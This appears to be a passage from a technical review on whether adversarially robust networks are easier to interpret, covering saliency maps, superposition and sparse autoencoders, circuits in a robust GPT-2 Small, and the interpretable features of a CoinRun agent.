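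In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) compared standard and robust networks on Fashion-MNIST (small gray pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and ImageNette (ten easy ImageNet classes). They measured sparsity by the Gini index, which is higher when a few pixels account for most of the saliency map. For faithfulness they used ROAD, a deletion test that fills the deleted pixels with plausible values so the network needs no retraining. A higher ROAD score means that deleting the highlighted pixels does more damage to the network's predictions. They scored both plain gradients and integrated gradients, which average gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one.

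| Standard → robust | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without attack | 89.9% → 79.9% | 90.9% → 80.5% | 96.3% → 70.8% |
| Sparsity, plain gradients | 0.54 → 0.74 | 0.49 → 0.68 | 0.51 → 0.53 |
| ROAD, plain gradients | 0.22 → 0.21 | 0.20 → 0.23 | 0.13 → 0.13 |
| ROAD, integrated gradients | 0.32 → 0.31 | 0.42 → 0.49 | 0.33 → 0.40 |

Robust training made the maps sparser in every case, although only slightly on ImageNette. The ROAD score, which measures faithfulness, rose only on CIFAR-10 for plain gradients and on two of the three datasets for integrated gradients. Bhusal and colleagues described robust networks as typically scoring higher, which is fair for integrated gradients but overstates the results for plain ones. Shah and colleagues had found a clearer advantage, but their test retrains a network and compares the top pixels with the bottom ones,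 so the two sets of results do not directly contradict each other.

Bhusal and colleagues also found that when they added random noise to an image without changing the predicted class, a robust network's map changed less than a standard network's. But the ratio of the change in the map to the change in the network's output was higher, and therefore worse, for robust networks on all three datasets. They took this as a sign that explanations can shift while the output stays nearly the same. At least part of the increase may have another cause. Robust training is designed to make the change in output small, so the ratio can rise even if the map is no less stable than before.

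As a remedy, they blurred the activations inside the network during robust training. This kept most of the sparsity and improved both kinds of stability. On ImageNette, it raised the ROAD score for plain gradients from 0.13 to 0.19 but lowered accuracy further, from 70.8% to 66.6%.

Bhusal and colleagues then showed plain gradient maps from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision, without revealing which network each map came from. The students rated, from 1 to 5, whether a map gave enough information to understand the model's decision. Maps from standard networks averaged 2.08, those from robust networks 2.99 and those from robust networks with blurring 3.33. Ratings of trust in the classification were 2.02, 3.08 and 3.14, in the same order. When the students compared the three maps side by side, 15% chose the standard network's as the most comprehensible,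 27% the robust network's and 58% the one with blurring. Several students complained that the standard maps were too noisy, while some found the robust ones sharp but incomplete.

People strongly prefer the maps of robust networks. Yet on Fashion-MNIST, one of the two datasets the students saw, the robust network's plain gradients were no more faithful by the deletion test than the standard network's. The students also had no way to check whether a map was right. Nobody asked them to predict how a network would classify a changed image, a test that would have shown whether they had learned anything about the model from the maps they trusted more.

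## Features and circuits inside robust networks

Gradients and saliency maps relate a network's output to its input, but they don't show how the network turns pixels into features and features into an answer. If robust training makes a network rely on things people can see, its internal units should be easier to describe, and the computation connecting them might be simpler too. Researchers have tested both ideas on image classifiers, toy networks and the language model GPT-2.

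### Guessing what activates a unit

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested whether people could work out what activates a single unit. In an image network, a unit is usually one channel, which responds to the same pattern at every position in the image. They picked 767 units at random from nine vision models, including standard and robust versions of ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer classifier.

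In each trial, a participant saw nine images that activated the unit strongly and nine that activated it as little as possible. Two new photographs, one from each extreme, appeared between the two sets, and the participant chose the one they thought activated the unit more. Guessing gives a score of 50%. Zimmermann and colleagues collected more than 130,000 responses from online workers and analyzed the 76,000 that passed their quality checks.

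Some participants got photographs as reference images, while others got feature visualizations. A feature visualization starts as random noise, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts its pixels to raise the unit's activation. This is almost the same procedure as an adversarial attack, so on a standard network it tends to produce noise-like patterns that mean nothing to people. Researchers usually shift and rotate the image between steps to suppress these patterns. A robust network should produce fewer of them even without this step.

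With photographs, people scored about 80% on every model, and most differences between models were not statistically significant. With feature visualizations, they scored lower on every model tested. Their visualization scores were higher for the robust ResNet-50 than for the standard one, and higher than for any other model except GoogLeNet, the older network for which researchers had originally tuned the method. Zimmermann and colleagues called the gain over the standard ResNet-50 "substantial and significant", but plotted it without stating a number. They concluded overall that no two models differed by a practically relevant amount, which is hard to reconcile with a substantial gain.

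Robust training improved the feature visualizations, but there is little sign that it made the units themselves easier to understand. People who saw photographs, which do not depend on the network's gradients, had no clear advantage with the robust model. An analyst who has example images would therefore gain little from its better visualizations, though they could still help where photographs are ambiguous. Zimmermann and colleagues gave the example of a unit that responds to feathers. The photographs that activate it most would nearly all show birds, so an observer could not tell whether it responds to feathers, beaks or blue sky. For agents, the benefit depends on whether feature visualization works at all, and it largely failed on an agent trained to play the game CoinRun.

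Even the 80% score overstates how well people understood the units. In the main test, the two photographs came from the extremes of activation in a large dataset. Zimmermann and colleagues made the test slightly harder for the standard ResNet-50 and one other model by choosing photographs from the 99th percentile instead. Scores fell sharply, and with feature visualizations they came close to chance. People had learned what activates a unit most, which is only a small part of its behavior. The researchers did not run this harder test on the robust model.

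*Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, a 2024 follow-up by Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, replaced the participants with an automatic measure of image similarity. Its average scores for models had a 0.98 correlation with the human ones, so they could apply it to 835 models, including the robust ResNet-50. All the averages were between 0.80 and 0.91, and GoogLeNet had the highest. No training method in use, including adversarial training, seems to make a large difference to how well people can describe single units from example images.

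### Why features might overlap

Single units may be the wrong thing to describe. A network can store more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in the space of activations and letting the directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. If $h$ is the list of activations in one layer, then roughly

$$h = \sum_i a_i f_i$$

where $f_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $a_i$ is how strongly the current input activates it. Two neurons can hold five features arranged like the spokes of a wheel. Each neuron then responds to several unrelated features, and a person who studies it alone will find no single meaning.

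The price of this arrangement is interference. If every direction has length one, reading off feature $j$ gives

$$f_j\cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i\neq j} a_i\,(f_i\cdot f_j)$$

The sum is an error from the other active features. It usually stays small because most features are inactive on any one input. Suppose a hundred other features each overlap with feature $j$ by 0.05. An ordinary input that fully activates three of them causes an error of 0.15, and the network can learn to ignore errors of that size. An attacker who activates all hundred by 0.1 causes an error of 0.5. These small activations add up just as tiny changes to thousands of pixels do.

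Nelson Elhage and colleagues suggested in 2022 that overlap between features is one source of adversarial examples. If they were right, robust training would make networks easier to interpret by reducing this overlap, which would leave fewer units with several meanings. Less overlap would also explain why robust networks tend to be less accurate, since it leaves room for fewer features.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested the mechanism on a problem simple enough to solve exactly. Each input contains several pieces of evidence for each of $k$ classes, and the correct answer is the class with the largest total. The network has to squeeze this input into $m$ numbers before answering. If $W_e$ is the matrix that does the squeezing and $w_a$ and $w_b$ are the directions the network uses to read off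 classes $a$ and $b$, then a perturbation $\delta$ changes the lead of $b$ over $a$ by

$$(w_b - w_a)\cdot W_e\,\delta$$

For a perturbation of fixed length, the change is largest when $\delta$ points along $W_e^{T}(w_b - w_a)$. The best attack therefore also changes the evidence for unrelated classes, in proportion to how much their directions overlap with $w_b - w_a$. Attacks found by projected gradient descent matched this prediction with a cosine similarity between 0.92 and 0.97 (1 would be a perfect match). When $m$ equaled $k$, the network gave every class its own direction, and all 1,000 attacks failed.

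Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers, a common type of image network, with a similar bottleneck before the last layer. They compared each attack's effect on the classes not involved with the effect predicted from the overlap between class directions. On the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 with a two-dimensional bottleneck but only 0.16 with ten dimensions. Overlap thus explains a lot about attacks on networks with a narrow bottleneck but little about attacks on those with a wider one. They concluded that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability but not necessary for it.

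Stevinson and colleagues argued that the same feature could be robust in one network and brittle in another, depending on which other features share its direction. In the earlier relabeling experiments on image classifiers, brittleness had looked like a property of patterns in the data. If Stevinson and colleagues are right, an analyst cannot tell from the data alone which features robust training will remove. They left the effect of adversarial training on the arrangement of features to future work.

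### Measuring overlap in robust image networks

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) studied adversarial training, beginning with toy networks that compress 100 input features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. In such a network, the degree of superposition, meaning the number of features per hidden unit, can be computed from the weights. When they made the input features rarer, the networks stored more of them and became more vulnerable to adversarial examples. When they trained the networks on adversarial examples, both superposition and vulnerability fell. In one closely compared pair of networks, the features of the standard network overlapped about twice as much as those of the robust one.

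The robust toy networks were often more robust than their level of superposition predicted. Gorton and Lewis conjectured that some arrangements of overlapping features are less vulnerable to attack than others, so the amount of overlap may explain only part of the networks' robustness.

In a real network, nobody knows the true features, so researchers estimate them with a sparse autoencoder, or SAE. An SAE is a second network that learns to rewrite the activations $h$ of the first as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary:

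$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h + b), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,z$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one dictionary entry, ideally a feature that a person can name, and $z$ gives the strength of each entry on the current input. ReLU sets negative values to zero. A common training loss is

$$\|h-\hat h\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$$

The first term penalizes reconstruction error, and the second penalizes total feature activation, which pushes most entries of $z$ to zero. Some SAEs drop the second term and keep only a fixed number of the largest entries.

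Gorton and Lewis trained SAEs on four ResNet-18 ImageNet classifiers, one standard and three trained against $\ell_2$ attacks of increasing size. They allowed 8, 16 or 32 active features at a time. At each setting, the SAEs reconstructed activations more accurately for more robust classifiers. Gorton and Lewis took this as evidence of less superposition, since an SAE with a limited number of active features should make larger errors when there are more features to account for.

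They also counted active SAE features on clean and attacked images. In the classifier's last stage, the average rose from 126 on clean images to 351 under projected gradient descent, as one would expect if attacks work by activating many overlapping features at once. The weaker fast gradient sign method raised it only to 128.

Reconstruction error is an indirect measure of overlap. Gorton and Lewis wrote that they had no hypothesis besides superposition for what could lower it. Robust training might also lower it by concentrating the activations along fewer directions, which would make them easier to compress even if the features overlapped just as much. Features confined to fewer directions could even overlap more. When Stevinson and colleagues used a stronger weight penalty to reduce the effective dimension of a vision transformer from 29 to 6, the correlation between overlaps and attacks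 rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Gorton and Lewis had no way to change superposition directly in a real network, so they could not test whether it made the ResNets vulnerable.

### When robust training adds features

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial training sometimes has the opposite effect. They measured superposition from how a network's total activation is shared among its SAE features. Let $p_i$ be the share that belongs to feature $i$, added up over many inputs. Then

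$$F = e^{H(p)}, \quad H(p) = -\sum_i p_i\log p_i, \qquad \psi = \frac{F}{N}$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the shares, $F$ is the effective number of features and $N$ is the number of neurons in the layer. Four features with equal shares give $F = 4$, so $\psi = 2$ in a layer of two neurons. If one feature has 97% of the activation and the other three have 1% each, $F$ is only about 1.2 and $\psi$ is about 0.6. When $\psi$ is above 1, the layer has more effective features than neurons, so some must overlap. In toy networks whose overlaps could be checked directly, the measure correlated strongly with the right answer (0.94).

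They trained networks of many sizes on handwritten digits, clothing pictures and CIFAR-10, with attacks of different strengths and between two and ten classes. Adversarial training raised $F$ to as much as double its original value on two-class problems, but with ten classes $F$ could fall by up to 60%. If superposition is what makes networks vulnerable, $F$ should have fallen in every case. Networks with eight hidden units lost features on every task, while networks with 512 gained them even with ten classes.

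According to Bereska and colleagues, a network with spare capacity adds features that help it resist attacks, while one that already needs all its capacity has to drop some. Both can happen in different layers of the same network. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, early layers lost up to half their effective features, while late layers ended up with as many as four times their original number. Cutting the network to a quarter of its original width eliminated the expansion in the late layers.

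Some of their results do not fit this scheme. In three-class problems, moderate adversarial training often increased $F$ and stronger training then reduced it below its starting value, which they could not explain. They also warned against treating $F$ as a literal count, because it varies with the SAE's settings. It is safer to use $F$ to compare networks analyzed in the same way.

Their findings may still be compatible with those of Gorton and Lewis. ImageNet has a thousand classes, so a ResNet-18 trained on it has little spare capacity and should lose features. The two measures also differ, since activations can be easier to reconstruct while being spread more evenly over the dictionary, which raises $F$. But having fewer overlapping features cannot explain in general why robust networks are easier to interpret. As Bereska and colleagues pointed out, either robust training makes networks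 more interpretable only when capacity is scarce, or it helps by replacing unreadable features with better ones, whether the number of features rises or falls.

### Which features disappear

The second possibility depends on which features a robust network drops. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) examined this in the same kind of toy network, with 100 input features and 20 hidden units. Elimadi divided the features in advance into 30 "robust" ones, which could be as large as 6, and 70 "non-robust" ones, which could be no larger than 0.2. At all four levels of sparsity tested, the adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features. A standard network kept all 100 at two of those levels.

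The experiment's design made this perfect match likely. The attack could change the input by 10% of its average length, or roughly 1 for features of these sizes. That is several times the largest value of any non-robust feature, so the attack could easily erase such a feature or create a false one. Like the faint background pixels in a linear classifier, these features cannot help the network under attack. The experiment shows that robust training removes weak signals, but in real images those signals may be meaningful to people.

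An earlier experiment with features of equal strength avoids this problem. The adversarially trained network again dropped more features than the standard one, and the features it dropped tended to interfere more with the rest. This held over the middle range of sparsity that Elimadi studied, but when features were very rare, both networks kept all of them.

A human test is needed to establish that the remaining features make sense to people, because SAE error and feature counts cannot show this. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) tested SAE features by asking participants to predict where in a new image a feature would be active and to describe what it represents. In an analysis covering 377 people and six vision transformers, features of four large general-purpose models were harder to interpret than those of ordinary classifiers of the same size. A model's performance on other tasks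 did not predict how interpretable its features were. Applying the same test to a standard and a robust network would show directly whether robust training gives SAE features that people can use.

### Circuits in a robust language model

The computation connecting features could be complicated even if every feature had a clear name. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) tested whether tidier features come with simpler computation in GPT-2 Small, an early language model with 124 million parameters.

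All the models started from the same trained copy of GPT-2 and trained further on the same billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in the same order. One received ordinary training, while six others also trained on adversarial perturbations. Because text has no pixels to adjust, Elimadi applied the perturbations to the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. Elimadi then selected the most robust of the four models that passed a check against false robustness. A ten-step attack raised its prediction loss by 0.36, compared with 1.64 for the standard model.

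The main task was to complete a sentence with the correct name. Given "After Anna and Tom reached the shop, Tom handed a book to", the model should continue with "Anna". Both models completed more than 99% of 1,000 such prompts correctly, so any difference in how they do the task is unlikely to come from one being worse at it.

With the same dictionary size and number of active features, an SAE reconstructed the robust model's activations with 2.65% less error than the standard model's. At the prompt positions that matter for the task, 1,196 SAE features were active in the robust model, 26% fewer than the 1,612 in the standard model. Elimadi got similar results after retraining the SAEs from two other random starting points.

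However, the robust model's behavior was not concentrated in a smaller share of its active features. Elimadi estimated how much each active feature contributed to the answer and counted how many it took to account for 90% of the total. The robust model needed 276 (23% of its active features) and the standard model needed 343 (21%). An analyst would have fewer features to inspect in the robust model, but they would not stand out more clearly from the rest.

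Elimadi next looked for circuits. GPT-2 Small can be drawn as a graph of 156 components joined by 32,491 connections, or edges. The procedure for finding a circuit has four steps:

1. Estimate how much each edge contributes to choosing the right name.
2. Keep the $k$ edges with the largest contributions.
3. Replace what flows through every other edge with its value on a prompt where the two names are swapped.
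4. Measure how much of the original behavior remains.

The measure of what remains is

$$\text{faithfulness}(k) = \frac{Y(\text{circuit}_k) - Y(\text{corrupt})}{Y(\text{clean}) - Y(\text{corrupt})}$$

where $Y$ is the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. $Y(\text{clean})$ comes from the intact model on the original prompt, and $Y(\text{corrupt})$ from the model with every edge replaced. A faithfulness of 1 means that the $k$ edges reproduce the full preference for the right name. Elimadi tried a fixed series of circuit sizes on 200 prompts and recorded the first that reached each target.

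| Faithfulness target | Edges, standard model | Edges, robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

At the lowest target, 70%, the standard model needed fewer edges, but this result matters less because Elimadi did not count anything below 85% as a faithful circuit. At 85%, the two models needed the same number of edges even though the robust model used 26% fewer features, so fewer features do not guarantee a smaller circuit. The robust model had a much smaller circuit only at the two highest targets.

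The other models in the experiment support this. As robustness increased across the six adversarially trained models, fewer features were active and the activations became more concentrated along a few directions. Five of the models needed 1,000 edges to reach 85% faithfulness, and the other needed 2,000. The features alone would have wrongly suggested that the circuits shrank steadily.

The advantage at high targets also appeared in the other robust models. All four that passed the check needed 1,000 or 2,000 edges to reach 90% and 2,000 to reach 95%. However, Elimadi compared them all with the same standard model, so if that model was unusual, it would affect every comparison. A second pair of models, trained on different text, partly addresses this concern. Its robust model needed 1,000 edges for 90% and 2,000 for 95%, while its standard model needed 4,000 and 8,000.

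The eightfold difference at 95% is fragile because it depends on a temporary rise in the robust circuit's faithfulness. With 1,000 edges, the standard model's circuit was 87% faithful and the robust model's was 91%. The standard circuit then improved slowly, reaching 91% with 8,000 edges. The robust circuit rose to 97% with 2,000 edges, fell to 92% with 4,000, and reached 98% with 8,000. If a circuit had to stay above 95% as it grew, the robust model would need 8,000 edges and the standard model 16,000, a twofold difference. The fourfold difference at 90% does not have this problem. Elimadi ran the search once per model and did not repeat it on other sets of prompts, so the chance variation in these numbers is unknown.

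The climb may be slow because the last part of the standard model's behavior comes from thousands of weak connections. Robust training may remove these connections for the same reason it removes faint background pixels from a linear classifier, but Elimadi did not test this explanation.

It is also unclear how much a smaller circuit would help a person understand the network. A circuit of 1,000 edges contains about 3% of the graph, but that is still far too many edges to take in at a glance. Elimadi measured how many edges reproduce the behavior and did not try to explain what they do. A larger circuit with a regular structure could be easier to understand than a small, irregular one.

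### A skill lost in training

Elimadi also tested the models on a task called Greater-Than. Given "The war lasted from 1743 to 17", the model should continue with a number above 43. The score is the total probability the model assigns to valid two-digit endings minus the total for invalid ones, so it ranges from −1 to 1. The standard model scored 0.671 and the robust one 0.442, a drop of about a third. Scores fell as robustness increased, while performance on the name task hardly changed.

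The robust model also used fewer SAE features on Greater-Than, 360 compared with 563. This 36% reduction is larger than the one on the name task, but it is weaker evidence of simplicity, since a model may use fewer features because it is doing less of the task. Elimadi therefore did not treat the Greater-Than results as a fair comparison of circuit size.

None of the networks in these experiments is a reinforcement learning agent, and this problem is especially likely to affect agents. The design that makes the GPT-2 comparison convincing is hard to copy with them, because robust and standard agents do not normally learn from the same data. Someone repeating the experiment on Pong could train both agents on one fixed recording of play, although agents are not usually trained this way. They would also have to compare the agents in situations that both handle equally well, because otherwise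 a smaller circuit might only mean that the robust agent had learned less of the game.

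## A CoinRun agent and the variety of its training levels

In 2020, Jacob Hilton and colleagues studied an agent that plays the game CoinRun and found several features that a person could name. They confirmed two of them by editing the network and watching how the agent failed. They barely used adversarial training, and credited the readable features to the variety of levels on which the agent had trained. If they were right, a robust agent's readable features might come from the variety of its training levels rather than from its robustness.

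Their agent played CoinRun, a side-scrolling game in which a character runs and jumps past buzzsaws, lava and moving enemies to reach a coin at the right end of the level. A program generates the levels at random, so an agent that trains on enough of them cannot succeed by memorizing a few routes. But random generation alone does not prevent memorization, since OpenAI's *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning* describes agents that memorized many randomly generated mazes.

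The network receives one 64-by-64 color image at a time and has no memory. The shades of two small squares in the top left corner of the image show how fast the character is moving horizontally and vertically. Only the coin brings a reward, so the value function is roughly the probability of finishing the level, with a small discount for time. The network's five convolutional layers detect patterns across the image, and further layers turn these patterns into one value estimate and nine action scores. The design it was based on had more convolutional layers, and Hilton and colleagues found that using five instead of twelve concentrated the object detectors in the third layer. The architecture is therefore probably part of the reason the features are readable.

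### Finding and naming the features

Hilton and colleagues first measured how much each part of the third layer contributed to the value estimate. Let $A(x)$ be that layer's activations on image $x$, and let $F$ be the rest of the network, so that $V(x) = F(A(x))$. They used integrated gradients, starting from zero activation instead of a blank image:

$$\left(\int_0^1 \nabla F\big(\alpha A(x)\big)\,d\alpha\right)\odot A(x)$$

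The integral averages the gradient as the activations grow from zero to their actual size, and $\odot$ multiplies each average by the matching activation. This gives one number, called an attribution, for each of the layer's 32 channels at each position in the image. The attributions add up to $V(x) - F(0)$. Coins usually have positive attributions because they raise the estimated chance of success, while enemies usually have negative ones.

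To find the main features, the researchers computed attributions for a few thousand game frames and arranged them in a table $M$, with a row for each position in each frame and a column for each channel. They then applied non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates a table by the product of two smaller ones with no negative entries:

$$M \approx WH$$

Each row of $H$ is a combination of channels that tend to contribute together, and $W$ gives the strength of each combination at each position. Attributions can be negative, so the researchers split them into positive and negative parts beforehand. Most combinations consisted almost entirely of one channel. To name them, the researchers looked at the parts of real game frames that most activated each one. Four combinations responded mainly to buzzsaws, coins, enemies moving left, and characters moving right.

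Coloring each feature on the screen made some of the agent's mistakes easy to diagnose. In one frame, the value estimate jumped from 95% to 98% because the coin detector responded to a curved yellow-brown shape in the background. In another, it fell from 94% to 85%, mainly because the buzzsaw detector responded to the agent's own gray-blue character. Both errors were too brief to affect the agent's behavior.

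### Blinding the agent to buzzsaws

If a feature really detects buzzsaws, an agent without it should run into more buzzsaws and otherwise play as before. Hilton and colleagues tested this by editing the weights. Let $v$ be the feature's direction in the space of channels. The matrix

$$P = I - \frac{vv^{T}}{\|v\|^2}$$

removes whatever lies along $v$ and leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged. They built $P$ into the next layer's weights, so the rest of the network no longer received the feature. They then ran each version of the agent on 10,000 levels and sorted the failures by cause.

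| Levels failed because of | Original agent | Buzzsaw feature removed | Left-moving enemy feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buzzsaw | 0.37% | 12.76% | 0.36% |
| Enemy moving left | 0.16% | 0.16% | 4.69% |
| Enemy moving right | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.97% |
| Several causes or other | 0.08% | 0.05% | 0.07% |

Without the buzzsaw feature, the agent failed because of buzzsaws about 34 times as often, and its other failures hardly changed. The other edit was less precise, perhaps because enemies can turn around. This is much better evidence than a sensible-looking saliency map because the researchers used their interpretation to predict the effect of changing the network.

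The interpretation was still incomplete. When buzzsaws were invisible, the original agent failed because of them on 32.20% of levels, far more often than the edited agent did when they were visible. The network must therefore have other ways of detecting buzzsaws. Repeating the edit made the agent at most about 50% blind to them before its other abilities suffered.

Researchers can also know what a feature detects without knowing what the agent pursues. In normal CoinRun levels, the coin always appears next to the wall at the end. Hilton and colleagues gave an example in which the value estimate should rise by 2% when the end comes into view. The network could add 1% for the coin and 1% for the wall, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall. These two methods would be nearly equivalent on the training levels, but their attributions would look very different.

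*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) moved the coin away from the wall during testing. The agent still headed for the end of the level and often skipped the coin. Researchers who applied Hilton and colleagues' method to such levels found that the value estimate responded far more strongly to the approaching wall than to the coin. Someone who saw a coin detector with positive attribution could easily have concluded that the agent was pursuing the coin.

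### The diversity hypothesis

The third layer detects objects, and CoinRun randomizes how objects are arranged. This match led Hilton and colleagues to propose the diversity hypothesis, which holds that a network will usually develop interpretable features if and only if its training data vary enough. The condition applies separately to each level of abstraction, so varied arrangements of objects should lead to interpretable object detectors but not to interpretable color detectors.

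They argued for "only if" on the grounds that people can interpret a feature only if it is fairly general, and training doesn't push a network to learn general features when it can memorize its training data. They meant "if" as a tendency, since a feature must also be relevant to the task. The other layers fit this argument. CoinRun contains few distinct visual patterns, and the early layers seemed mostly to recognize memorized arrangements of colors. The game's overall dynamics are also simple, and the late layers seemed to respond to hard-to-decipher mixtures of objects.

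To test the hypothesis, Hilton and colleagues trained agents on fixed sets of between 100 and 100,000 levels, with two agents for each number of levels. Two researchers then judged whether each agent's main features were interpretable, based on whether each feature consistently responded to the same objects and whether its effect on the value estimate made sense. In the table below, success is the average for the two agents, and the share of interpretable features is the average of four ratings, one from each researcher for each agent.

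| Training levels | Success on unseen levels | Interpretable features | Lowest and highest rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% | 4% and 53% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% | 6% and 23% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% | 10% and 21% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% | 24% and 45% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% | 54% and 90% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% | 75% and 90% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% | 70% and 96% |

All the agents completed more than 99% of their training levels, so even the ones with few interpretable features had learned to play those levels. The value estimate of an agent trained on 100 levels rose smoothly as the agent played, which suggests that it had memorized how long each level took. Its features focused on irrelevant background objects.

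The overall trend is large, but the ratings are rough. For one of the agents trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 53% of the features interpretable and the other judged 9% interpretable. The researchers were not supposed to know how many levels an agent had trained on, but they could sometimes guess from the smoothness of its value estimate. They also stopped rating once they thought the trend was clear, which introduced selection bias. Hilton and colleagues described the results as mainly illustrative and the hypothesis as "highly unproven".

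The researchers counted attributions to background objects as senseless, but an agent that has memorized 100 levels might use a background object to tell where it is. An attribution that highlighted the object would then be faithful, but they would still have marked it down. The ratings therefore partly measure whether an agent uses what people think it should use.

Interpretability also did not simply follow from generalization, as the hypothesis proposes it should. Between 100 and 1,000 training levels, success on unseen levels rose by 11 percentage points, but the share of interpretable features did not rise. Most of the increase in interpretability came between 1,000 and 30,000 training levels.

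### Why feature visualization produced clouds of color

Hilton and colleagues named the CoinRun features from real game frames because feature visualization produced recognizable patterns only for the first layer. For deeper neurons, it produced featureless clouds of color.

The researchers tried shifting the image by larger and smaller amounts between steps, penalizing extreme colors, and using other targets, such as combinations of channels instead of single neurons. They also retrained the agent on randomly generated character and object images, and on images with added noise. None of this noticeably improved the pictures. They experimented only briefly with adversarial training and reported no separate results for it.

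They attributed this to how little visual ability CoinRun requires. An agent can recognize a buzzsaw from a small arrangement of pixels that occurs nowhere else in the game. This shortcut works on real frames but gives unpredictable results on the far larger set of images that the optimization can produce.

Other agents have given slightly better results. *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2018) released agents trained by seven algorithms on 55 Atari games and tried feature visualization on some of them. In the submarine game Seaquest, an image optimized for an output of Rainbow, a more complex successor to DQN, seemed to show the submarine's position and the seabed. Images for the outputs of an ordinary DQN were unreadable. In Freeway, where the player crosses a busy road, one of three Rainbow neurons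 seemed to respond to the lanes.

As with CoinRun, real frames were more informative. Such and colleagues watched activations during play and noticed that one neuron in an agent trained by a third algorithm, Ape-X, responded to submarines. They confirmed this by finding the image patches that activated the neuron most. They found no such neuron in agents trained by evolutionary algorithms, whose activity seemed more spread out. The learning algorithm can therefore affect how easy an agent is to interpret, even in the same game.

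Hilton and colleagues left open two questions about robustness. The first is whether adversarial training, among other techniques, could make feature visualization work for agents trained in narrow environments. The robust ResNet-50 that Zimmermann and colleagues tested produced better visualizations than the standard one, which makes this plausible. The second question is whether the hard-to-interpret features that arise in narrow environments are related to the non-robust features of image classifiers.

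Robust training may affect some features differently from others. A small perturbation might well reverse a shortcut based on a few pixels, but a background object large enough to see would survive it, just as a bright watermark survives robust training in a linear classifier. Robust training might therefore remove pixel shortcuts from an agent trained on 100 levels but leave it dependent on memorized scenery.

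### Later evidence on variety

No later study appears to have repeated the feature ratings with different numbers of levels or settled either open question. *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021) varied the number of levels from 1 to 10,000 and found that more levels improved generalization, but did not test interpretability. Trim and Grayston (2024) found features for walls and paths in an agent trained on randomly generated mazes, but did not compare it with an agent trained on only a few mazes. *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applied several interpretability methods to five CoinRun agents, but trained them all on 10 levels.

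The number of levels is also a crude measure of variety. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the moved-coin result and then varied the coin's position during training. An agent that had seen coins only in the last fifth of the level learned to collect them anywhere. Adding 100,000 levels with the coin at the end would not have provided this variety, which supports the idea that training levels need to vary in the right respect.

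Variety in appearance has had mixed effects. In *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*, Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019) trained simulated robot arms to reach a target, with and without random changes to the colors and textures of everything else in view. Among agents that received only camera images, those trained with the changes relied on fewer and more reliable visual cues. The changes also gave the networks' visual filters larger weights or a clearer spatial structure. But some of these agents did worse on the simulator's plain default appearance, which suggests they had overfitted to the random colors. Dai and colleagues also warned that their visualizations did not always agree with their numerical measures.

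Two experiments on other kinds of models are consistent with the CoinRun results. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found that small networks trained on simple logical tasks had fewer competing circuits that could explain the same behavior when the training data were more evenly distributed. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) trained language models to show particular quirks and found that changing how the training data were produced substantially affected interpretability, even when the quirk, its strength and the training method stayed the same.

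### Separating variety from robustness

The CoinRun experiment shows that an agent can have many interpretable features without adversarial training, and that changing only its training levels can greatly alter how many it has. Adversarial training could still make agents easier to interpret, but a comparison of a robust and a standard agent would have to rule out differences in the variety of what they see during training. Adversarial training adds altered versions of every frame, and a robust agent may also play differently and so encounter different screens.

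A suitable experiment would train agents on few levels and on many, with and without adversarial training. Based on Hilton and colleagues' ratings, roughly 20% of the standard agents' features should be interpretable with 100 levels and 84% with 100,000. Robust agents trained on 100 levels should stay near 20% if level variety is what matters, but score well above that if resistance to perturbations matters by itself. Agents trained on 100,000 levels would be less informative because they have little room to improve. Training a further group on images with random noise of the same size as the adversarial perturbations would show whether altering images helps even when the alterations aren't chosen to cause errors.

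In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained standard and robust CoinRun agents on 200 levels. On unseen levels without an attack, the two had almost identical average rewards, 6.65 and 6.66. Under an attack that changed each pixel by up to 5/255, the standard agent's reward fell to 3.36 while the robust agent's stayed at 6.67. Oikarinen and colleagues did not examine the agents' features.

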